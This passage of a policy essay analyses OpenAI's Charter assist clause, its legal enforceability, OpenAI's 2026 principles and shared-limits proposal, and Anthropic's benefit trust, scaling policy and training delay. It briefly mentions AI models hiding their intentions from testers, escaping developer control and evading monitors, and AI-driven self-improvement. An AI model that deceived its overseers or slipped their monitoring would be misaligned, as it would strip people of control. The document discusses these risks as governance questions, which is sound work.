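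The stronger lawsuit would come from an investor who did not know about the promise. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. If its prospectus left out the clause and the board later had the company stop competing, someone who paid $100 a share and saw the price drop to $40 could seek up to $60 a share, arguing that OpenAI had concealed an important risk. OpenAI could avoid this by explaining in the prospectus that the Charter might require it to stop competing, though some investors might then press the company to drop the clause before they bought.

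### False statements under SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models or about how they manage those risks, and the largest developers also must not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act.

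The attorney general could argue that the clause is a statement about managing catastrophic risk, because OpenAI explained it as a way to leave time for safety precautions. If OpenAI's directors had secretly decided never to help a rival but kept advertising the clause, readers would be misled about how the company would behave in a dangerous race.

The main obstacle is the law's narrow scope. It defines catastrophic risk as particular dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The clause, however, addresses a race between companies. The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect OpenAI if it honestly thought a rival didn't qualify. It is also unclear whether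 leaving a 2018 document online counts as making a statement now.

OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by writing the clause into its SB 53 framework. Failing to comply would then be a violation in itself, whatever OpenAI had said about it. But the company could later amend the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. And a $1 million penalty would matter little to a company deciding whether to give up a lead in AGI.

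### Why a court would hardly order OpenAI to help

The rival would probably want OpenAI's help more than its money. When damages would be inadequate, a court can order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. A plaintiff could plausibly argue that no sum of money replaces a safer path to AGI. But California courts cannot specifically enforce an agreement whose terms are too uncertain to show what the company must do, and a judge who enforced the assist clause would have to write most of those terms.

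A judge who ordered OpenAI to assist a rival would also have to supervise that assistance. If OpenAI sent its least experienced researchers or its oldest chips, the rival would return to court, and the judge would need to assess how useful they were. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forcing companies to share with competitors would turn courts into "central planners", deciding prices and quantities. That was an antitrust case, but a judge enforcing the Charter would face the same task.

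No court could make OpenAI's researchers work for the rival. In *Lumley v. Wagner*, an English case of 1852, a theatre manager hired the opera singer Johanna Wagner, who then agreed to sing for a competitor. The court forbade her to sing at the competitor's theatre but would not order her to perform for the manager who had hired her. A judge might similarly find it easier to order OpenAI to stop training new models than to order it to assist a rival. Even that order would be hard to police, and a judge would be reluctant to reduce competition to enforce a promise for which OpenAI had received nothing in return.

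A court could more easily enforce a detailed agreement. In 2001 the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meat company IBP after Tyson tried to back out. The companies had already settled the price and terms, so the court did not have to invent them. If OpenAI signed a merger agreement with a rival and the competition authorities approved it, a court might well force OpenAI to complete the merger. A contract to lease named data centres for a year would also be much easier to enforce than the Charter.

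## The 2026 call to honour the clause and OpenAI's new principles

A rival would struggle to enforce the assist clause in court, but anyone can ask OpenAI to honour it. In March 2026 an essayist did so, arguing that the condition for triggering the clause had already been met. OpenAI kept competing. In April Sam Altman published five new principles that leave out the clause's promise. In November he and Greg Brockman proposed that all leading laboratories accept shared limits on how capable AI becomes.

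### The essay's premises

The essayist combined Altman's predictions about AGI with a public ranking that placed rivals' models above OpenAI's, and reasoned that if AGI was near and OpenAI was behind, a rival must be close to building it first.

Using Altman's own predictions was shrewd. OpenAI never specified whose estimate counts, so it could reject an outside forecast, but it can't easily reject one from its chief executive. Some of the predictions, however, fall well short of what the clause requires. The first on the essay's list comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which called it "conceivable" that AI systems would exceed experts' skill in most domains within ten years. Something conceivable can still be unlikely, and the period in the Charter's example is only two years.

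OpenAI has also defined AGI in different ways. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention economically valuable work. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to the blog Tech Trenches. A prediction made under one definition may fail under another. A system could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be unable to keep a client's accounts for a year without supervision.

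Altman may have had OpenAI in mind when he predicted AGI soon. If he expected OpenAI to build it within two years, his prediction would be evidence that AGI was near, but also evidence against a rival building it first.

The ranking had to fill that gap, but it is weak evidence. Public rankings compare released models, either on set questions or by asking users which answer they prefer, whereas the clause depends on who will build a future system. On rankings that use chess-style ratings, a 20-point lead means users prefer the leader's answer only about 53% of the time. A laboratory can lose first place and regain it with its next release, and it may already have a better unreleased model. A rival that led for a year on tests of real paid work would be a much stronger candidate.

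The argument also requires the rival to be value-aligned and safety-conscious. By the autumn, OpenAI would have found it awkward to deny that its main competitors were. Altman had publicly agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei about pacing AI development, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google since July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. But these companies were still in the kind of race that OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

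The essayist had good reason to ask OpenAI how it assesses its rivals, but the two premises do not show that any rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

### The arithmetic of the trigger

If a laboratory's chance of success is the same every year, an even chance of success within two years means about a 29% chance each year, because the chance of failing in both years is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

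The chance could also rise over time. A rival with a 15% chance in the first year would need a chance of about 41% in the second to reach 50% overall. OpenAI might therefore have to stop competing with a rival that would very probably not build AGI in the next 12 months.

Forecasts for the whole field must also be adjusted for the chance that a particular rival gets there first. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within two years, and if it does, one rival has a 50% chance of being first. That rival then has a 30% chance of building AGI first within two years, well below the 50% trigger. To pass the trigger, its chance of being first would have to exceed about 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6).

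| Chance that anyone builds AGI within two years | Chance for a rival with half the field's share | Share a rival must exceed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 100%, so no rival can qualify |
| 60% | 30% | 83% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 67% |
| 90% | 45% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If "success" means being first, a rival qualifies only when it is more likely to be first than all other laboratories combined, including OpenAI. At most one project can qualify at a time, which fits the clause's reference to "this project".

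But OpenAI wrote "success", which could mean building AGI at all, even a few months after someone else. Several laboratories could then qualify at once. For example, three rivals that each had a 55% chance of building AGI within two years would all qualify. If their chances are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same breakthrough and succeed or fail together, that chance is 55%.

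A forecast for the field is therefore of little use for judging one laboratory's chance of success unless the forecaster also knows how strongly the laboratories' chances are correlated. If three laboratories are equally likely to succeed, a 60% chance that at least one does could mean 26% each if they are independent, or 60% each if they succeed or fail together. The leading laboratories use similar methods and learn from one another's releases, so treating them as independent would probably understate each one's chance.

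The purpose of the clause favours counting any success rather than only being first. With four evenly matched laboratories, none could have more than a 25% chance of being first, so under the narrower meaning the clause would not apply in the closest and most dangerous race. A trigger that almost never applies would make the promise worthless. The broader meaning would leave OpenAI to choose which of several qualifying rivals to help, but OpenAI could resolve that difficulty by agreement.

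### Applying forecasts

No single laboratory can be more likely to build AGI than the field as a whole. If a forecaster's median date for AGI, the date by which she thinks it has an even chance of arriving, is more than two years away, then by her estimate no rival meets the Charter's example on either meaning of "success". If the rate of arrival is constant, a median four years away gives the whole field a 29% chance within two years, and a median ten years away gives it 13%. A median one year away gives it 75%, and a rival would then need more than a two-thirds chance of being first to meet the example.

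Most published forecasts concern the whole field, and their results depend heavily on how they define the milestone. A 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, asked about two similar milestones. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that every occupation would be automated by 2116. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the dates are a poor guide now, but the 69-year gap shows why it matters what a forecast measures before it is applied to the Charter. Both milestones are also more demanding than the Charter's, which requires AI to outperform people only at "most" economically valuable work.

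OpenAI's leaders are far more confident. At a launch briefing in September 2026, Brockman spoke of an AGI era and said he thought they had got there, according to remarks that Axios reported and the blog Tech Trenches quoted. Tech Trenches fairly objects that a launch briefing does not demonstrate this, and that the Charter's definition can at least be compared with the work people are paid to do. A company that believed its system met the definition could publish the system's results across a representative range of occupations.

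The clause has lapsed if Brockman is right, because no rival can then come close to building AGI "before we do". If he is sincere but wrong, he would find it hard to argue that a rival with comparable models has less than an even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI's leaders therefore strengthen the case for honouring the clause whenever they describe AGI as very near but not yet here.

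Brockman also noted that AGI no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contracts, since the company and Microsoft dropped the term from their deal in April, but the assist clause still depends on it. OpenAI could publish its estimate of each leading rival's chances of building AGI as the Charter defines it, or ask outside experts for one, as it agreed to do in 2025 when Microsoft's rights were at stake.

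### The five principles of April 2026

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles on April 26, shortly before the trial of Musk's lawsuit:

- Democratization: resist the concentration of power, and make key decisions about AI through democratic processes, not only in AI laboratories.
- Empowerment: give users wide freedom, but err on the side of caution when the risks are uncertain.
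- Universal prosperity: build enough computing infrastructure to make AI cheap and widely available.
- Resilience: work with companies, governments and society on new risks.
- Adaptability: change position as OpenAI learns more.

heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the result as less about AGI and more about power. That is a reasonable description of the emphasis, but the headline goes too far, because the mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The larger changes concern what OpenAI promises to do about it.

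| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and start assisting | No equivalent |
| Others building AGI | OpenAI's mission is fulfilled if its work "aids others" to succeed | No equivalent |
| Working with other developers | A commitment, with an example of a trigger | An expectation that OpenAI will need to collaborate at times |
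| Meaning of AGI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No definition |
| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No equivalent |
| Future changes | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will explain when, how and why its principles change |

The closest replacement for the assist clause appears under resilience. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

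This passage is broader than the assist clause in one useful respect, because it can apply even when no one is ahead of OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each find that their newest models can hide their intentions from the people testing them. The assist clause might not apply because neither rival is ahead, but the April principles would give OpenAI a reason to work with both rivals on the problem and wait for a solution before training a stronger model.

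Altman wrote "we expect there will be periods", which is a prediction. He did not commit OpenAI to start such a period, say who would decide that one had begun, or promise that OpenAI would stop competing during it. OpenAI could share research on deceptive models and still launch rival products.

### Which text governs

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on June 24, 2026, with no notice that the company had replaced it. Not For Private Gain found the clause there in September. On that page, OpenAI still says the Charter "describes the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

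The company uses almost the same language about Altman's list. In its public policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) said that "five core principles" guide its work, and in September its policy page still presented them as guiding how it builds AI. Neither page mentions the Charter, and neither does Altman's essay. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether the Charter or Altman's list prevails if the two conflict.

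There is a case for both the clause and the new principles. The five principles are newer, and people usually assume that a later statement replaces an earlier one. OpenAI also cites them when it explains its policies to governments, and an employee who asked in late 2026 what the company stood for would probably hear about them.

The Charter has stronger formal standing than OpenAI's 2026 principles. In its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI described the Charter as containing the principles the company "will use" to carry out its mission. No similar agreement covers the 2026 principles.

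Altman said OpenAI would explain when, how and why its operating principles change. If the new list had replaced the assist clause, OpenAI should therefore have announced that and given its reasons. It didn't, so outsiders are entitled to assume that the clause still stands.

OpenAI benefits from leaving the Charter's status unclear. It can cite the Charter to regulators who ask about its commitments and the five principles to investors who ask about its strategy. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity with one sentence on the Charter's page, but that might start a dispute with the attorneys general or shareholders.

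### From pacing to shared limits

In the autumn, Altman described a future in which no laboratory would have to yield because none would be allowed to get too far ahead. In September he wrote that avoiding both a loss of human control and a dangerous concentration of power meant "walking a narrow middle path", with no single country or laboratory holding outsized power. He added that pacing did "not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had started writing safety cases before major training runs. These are structured arguments that a project is safe enough to go ahead.

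In mid-October Altman told employees about three possible endings to the AI race, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. In the first, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's computing power. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, the leading laboratories would merge into one organisation resembling CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, one company would build a self-improving AI and use its power to cut competitors off from chips. Altman called that outcome terrible and reportedly preferred the international body.

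The Demis plan resembles the assist clause, since laboratories would stop competing and pool their work. But every laboratory would join on similar terms, so none would have to admit that it had lost. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) adds that OpenAI intended to decide within a year which path to support formally. Altman also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. If that report is accurate, he told staff almost the opposite of what the assist clause says. These accounts all rely on unnamed people who knew about the briefing, so his exact words are uncertain.

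### The statement of November 30

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on November 30, 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They propose two principles for the industry:

- There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.
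- A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold.

They want developers to agree on these standards while still competing commercially and nationally. They write that OpenAI believes in "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", not in a race with a single winner.

They favour measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 in one place and 1 in 16 in another, its perplexity over the two is 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on November 22, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve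 human control*, and the company now publishes its scores.

Perplexity is easier to check than a forecast about AGI, but it has weaknesses as a legal or industrial limit. Scores depend on the text that the testers choose, and a model that saw the text in training will look better than it is. Further training can also make a model much better at tasks such as operating a computer without making it better at predicting text. The score also doesn't directly compare models with people, who are already worse than language models at predicting the next word but remain better at many other things.

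OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is probably a better starting point than comparing intelligence, because a laboratory can test it by planting bad behaviour in a model and counting how often its monitors detect it.

The proposal leaves out much of what would make it binding. It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to one that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman acknowledged in a post the same day that it was a "high-level idea" and that "the details will matter a lot" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

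A new body could supply some of these details. According to Infobae, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It would be modelled on the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

The ideas underlying the November statement go back at least to 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI suggested that governments could set up a project for many existing developers to join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. It also proposed an international inspectorate like the IAEA. OpenAI held these ideas alongside the assist clause for years without suggesting that one replaced the other.

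### Whether shared limits improve on the clause

Supporters of the November proposal can argue that it addresses the race more directly. The assist clause slows only OpenAI, and only if OpenAI decides that a suitable rival is ahead. It has no effect when OpenAI leads. A shared limit would apply to whichever company was ahead, and no company would have to judge a competitor's values or forecast its success.

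The race models give this argument some support. In Gan's model, a common speed limit reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than removing one of three laboratories did, which makes sense because the other two would still have a reason to hurry.

Shared limits would also leave several strong companies in the market, whereas giving OpenAI's chips and researchers to the leader might create the single dominant developer that Altman fears. And a company loses less ground by being cautious when its rivals must follow the same rule. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic has also delayed a training run. If each company had known that the other was pausing, both could have paused for longer with less fear of falling behind.

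One objection is that the proposal depends on others, whereas OpenAI made its 2018 promise alone. If Meta or a Chinese laboratory refuses to accept limits, OpenAI can keep competing and say that it tried. The plan would also face a serious antitrust obstacle, while OpenAI could probably stop competing lawfully if it made the decision alone.

The proposal also takes effect too late to replace the clause. The Charter addresses the final years before AGI, whereas the new limits concern superintelligence, which is more advanced than AGI. A company could race to AGI without breaking those limits, unless the first threshold turned out to be very low.

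In 2026 OpenAI treats competition as a protection against concentrated power, whereas in 2018 it saw competition near the end of AGI development as the danger. Not For Private Gain quotes Brockman as once saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In November he signed a statement that developers "must continue to compete". Someone could hold both views, since a company can compete without needing to win. But the statement doesn't describe a point at which OpenAI would stop competing.

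In OpenAI's statement, Altman and Brockman write that they would prefer no superintelligence at all to one that caused people to lose control of their future. This is as demanding as anything in the Charter. They say every frontier laboratory should make this commitment, and OpenAI does not make it conditional on what others do. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system took away human control, just as it decides whether a rival is value-aligned.

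Shared limits would be the better policy for the industry if the main laboratories accepted them and someone could check compliance. As a promise by OpenAI, they are weaker than the assist clause, because OpenAI need not give up anything significant until others agree. Keeping both would make more sense. For example, OpenAI could commit to seeking shared limits until the end of 2027 and, if the talks failed, to asking an outside panel whether any rival met the Charter's conditions. Other laboratories would have more reason to take its proposal seriously if OpenAI had said what it would do without their agreement.

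## Anthropic's benefit trust and its conditional pause

Dario Amodei argued for a "merge and assist" clause while at OpenAI, but Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving, does not appear to have made a similar promise. Anthropic relies instead on a trust that can choose most of its directors, and on a safety policy that since February 2026 has called for a pause only when the company has a significant lead. On November 30, the day Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also asked Congress to regulate the pace of AI development.

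### The benefit in the certificate

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) found that in 2021 the benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer instead to the long-term benefit of humanity, as does the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. The newer wording suits a cautious board better, since a delay slows technological improvement but may still serve humanity in the long term.

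Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of this benefit, even if doing so reduced near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Anyone who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to claim that a safety delay surprised them.

Going public made it much easier for stockholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. At a private PBC, stockholders need 2% of the shares to sue. Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and 2% of that would have been $30 billion of stock. Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, $2 million of stock has been enough, or about 18,800 shares at the November 30 closing price. An investor who thought the board too cautious could sue as easily as one who thought it reckless, though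 either would still have to overcome the safe harbour.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted to commit the company to safety while allowing investors to make a profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that they supplemented the public benefit corporation form with a trust that holds a special class of shares. These Class T shares let the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, but they pay nothing and normally carry no vote on other company business. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and choose their own successors.

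*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board as it stood in early October, before the share sale. The board had seven seats, of which the Trust could fill four. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. One of the Trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. Because the chief executive could break a tie, the directors chosen by stockholders could outvote those chosen by the Trust until the trustees filled the seat.

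The Trust's power is indirect even when it has a majority. It cannot dismiss the chief executive or set the company's strategy. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to delay a model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them with people who agreed. The new directors would still have to balance profit against the mission themselves. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring made the same point about the directors its Foundation appoints.

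The Trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee more recently.

The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders, but their most visible work has been choosing directors. They elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The appointments support this view, since none of the three is known for work on AI safety. Their experience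 of large companies could still help them question management, provided they have independent technical advice.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's share sale gave its seven co-founders lasting control over most of the decisions that the Trust does not make. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
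| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the co-founders normally decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so Amodei needs at least three of the other six to agree with him. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally cast in proportion to those of Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus.

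This arrangement can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without payment. Public investors would then control general votes, but the Trust would keep its right to elect most of the board. Directors would also move to staggered three-year terms, which would slow any investor trying to take over the remaining seats.

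### Who can overrule the trustees

The main criticism of the Trust is that stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions, which allow changes to the Trust and its powers if enough stockholders agree. An earlier AI Lab Watch post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch later obtained the certificate from Delaware and found the voting thresholds for altering the Trust's rights. It considered this a small improvement, but its main concerns remained.

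A second criticism is that Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. According to loops, stockholders cannot use the certificate alone to override the Trust. They can convert the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. loops therefore infers that the power to dismantle the Trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

The size of the majority required to change the Trust matters a great deal now that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. If their votes counted towards such a change, they would need only a third of the remaining votes to meet a two-thirds requirement, but 60% of them to meet an 80% requirement.

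Anthropic replies that the Trust is an experiment and that it needs a way to correct mistakes. Its filing gave a similar reason for planning what happens if the Class T stock ceases to exist: to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is reasonable for a new kind of institution, because trustees who choose their own successors could also lose sight of the mission, and nobody could then remove them. But Anthropic could keep the failsafe and still publish the agreement.

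The filing answered part of the criticism. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely by how much stock they have pledged to charity. Outside investors therefore have less power over the Trust than critics feared, and the employees with the most votes have given up part of their financial interest. However, the Trust exists partly to check Anthropic's leaders, who are now among the people who can overrule it.

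Google and Amazon, both large investors, have no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but they have other influence because they supply much of its computing power. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic would owe roughly $5 billion to $7 billion during a six-week pause, although it could use much of the capacity to serve customers and do safety research. A two-year pause would be far harder to afford unless customers kept buying its existing models.

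### The pledge to pause and its revision

Anthropic made its clearest promise to stop in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023. The company defined a series of safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready, it would pause training more powerful ones until the necessary safeguards were in place.

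The pledge did not depend on what rivals were doing, but Anthropic soon added an exception. In the 2024 version, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, gave competition much more weight in the decision to pause. The news site Semafor reported that month that Anthropic no longer pledged to pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

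Suppose tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that Anthropic needs four months to secure it. Under the original policy, the company had to stop training more powerful models for those four months. Under version 3.0, it should still stop if its nearest competitor is a year behind, but it can continue if that competitor is two weeks behind.

The argument for the change is that pausing alone may achieve very little. If Anthropic stopped while an equally advanced but less careful company continued, the danger would be almost the same, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the technology developed. But every company in a close race can make this argument, and caution matters most when the race is close.

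Amodei's account of the industry suggests the new condition will rarely apply. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the gap between leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to 12 months. Anthropic would almost never have to pause if a significant lead means six months, but the promise would matter much more if it means six weeks.

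### Restraint for leaders, withdrawal for followers

OpenAI promised to stop competing if it fell behind a suitable rival, whereas Anthropic now accepts a duty to pause only if it is ahead. The table shows what each company would have to do if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate and both kept their commitments.

| Position | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is far ahead and close to AGI | Stops competing and assists, if it considers Anthropic suitable | Pauses until its safeguards are ready |
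| Anthropic is slightly ahead and close to AGI | The same | May continue |
| OpenAI is ahead | May continue | May continue |

The two promises could work well together in the second case. If OpenAI withdrew, Anthropic's narrow lead might become a significant one, and Anthropic would then have to use it for safety. But the lead would stay narrow if a third competitor were close behind, and Google, which released several frontier models in the autumn of 2026, could easily be that competitor.

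If OpenAI is ahead, neither promise slows anyone down. A company with Anthropic's policy also never has to help a rival that has overtaken it, however careful that rival is. The company can keep competing until it regains the lead, and only then consider whether to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader pauses, offers some support for Anthropic's approach. A leader also has time to pause, since a laboratory eight months ahead could spend five months on safety and still be first. But the pause would have to end as the lead disappeared, even if the safety work was unfinished.

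A pause by the leading company is also simpler to carry out. Anthropic can stop training without choosing a partner, handing over its secrets or signing an agreement that might break antitrust law. OpenAI's promise is more demanding, but keeping it would do more to reduce the number of competitors.

### Whether Anthropic has promised to assist a rival

Neither the benefit stated in Anthropic's certificate nor its scaling policy commits the company to assisting a competitor, and no such promise appears in press accounts of Amodei's 2026 essays. Anthropic's leaders discussed merging with OpenAI in November 2023, but the terms would have put them in charge, so the talks are not evidence that Anthropic would yield to a competitor.

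The closest Amodei has come to such a promise is a remark in his November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This covers stopping but not assisting a rival, and it applies only if Anthropic concludes that nobody can build AI safely. It gives Anthropic no reason to step aside for a rival that it believes could do so more safely.

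Anthropic's purpose is also less suited to such a promise than OpenAI's. OpenAI can fulfil its mission by helping others build safe AGI, but Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI, which most naturally describes its own work. A board that wanted to help a rival could argue that it was promoting responsible development by someone else, and the safe harbour would probably protect that decision.

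Helping a rival would still need broad support inside Anthropic. A merger, for example, would need approval from the board, where the Trust can elect a majority. The founders could then use their 50.1% to accept or reject the deal, unless the certificate requires a higher vote. Neither the Trust nor the founders could easily force a merger on the other.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up. He proposed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but thezvi concluded from the company's October filing that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

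Anthropic then let researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, so its publication suggests that the evaluators had some independence.

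The six-week delay came soon afterwards. In a second essay, Amodei said Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

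Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These measures suggest that the company is using the delay for safety work.

A six-week delay matters when competitors are only a few months apart. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic gave up about as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks a year earlier. But the delay covers only the pretraining of one model, so Anthropic could keep improving and selling the models it already had. Investors showed no sign of alarm, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

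The delay also went beyond what thezvi had expected from the filing, since Anthropic acted without waiting for the rest of the industry. Amodei did not present the delay as something the scaling policy required. When a company is more cautious than its written policy, outsiders have no rule for judging whether it stopped for long enough.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. The source is partisan, and neither WPXI nor Mathur mentions a hold, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

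### The proposals for Congress

Amodei no longer thinks voluntary action is enough. He welcomed voluntary agreements such as the White House accord but argued that one company going back on its word could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He asked Congress for five rules:

- Companies would assess the risks of frontier models before training them or using them internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
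- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve future models.
- Regulators could block training or deployment if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

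The last rule resembles the pledge that Anthropic weakened in February. The company would again have to stop if its safeguards fell behind, but so would its American competitors, so its main objection to stopping alone would no longer apply.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei called the full version, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Yet on thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to automate this work, and the company told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed. The plan is compatible with Amodei's warning if people stay involved and set the pace, but a company under that competitive pressure has a strong incentive to minimize their involvement.

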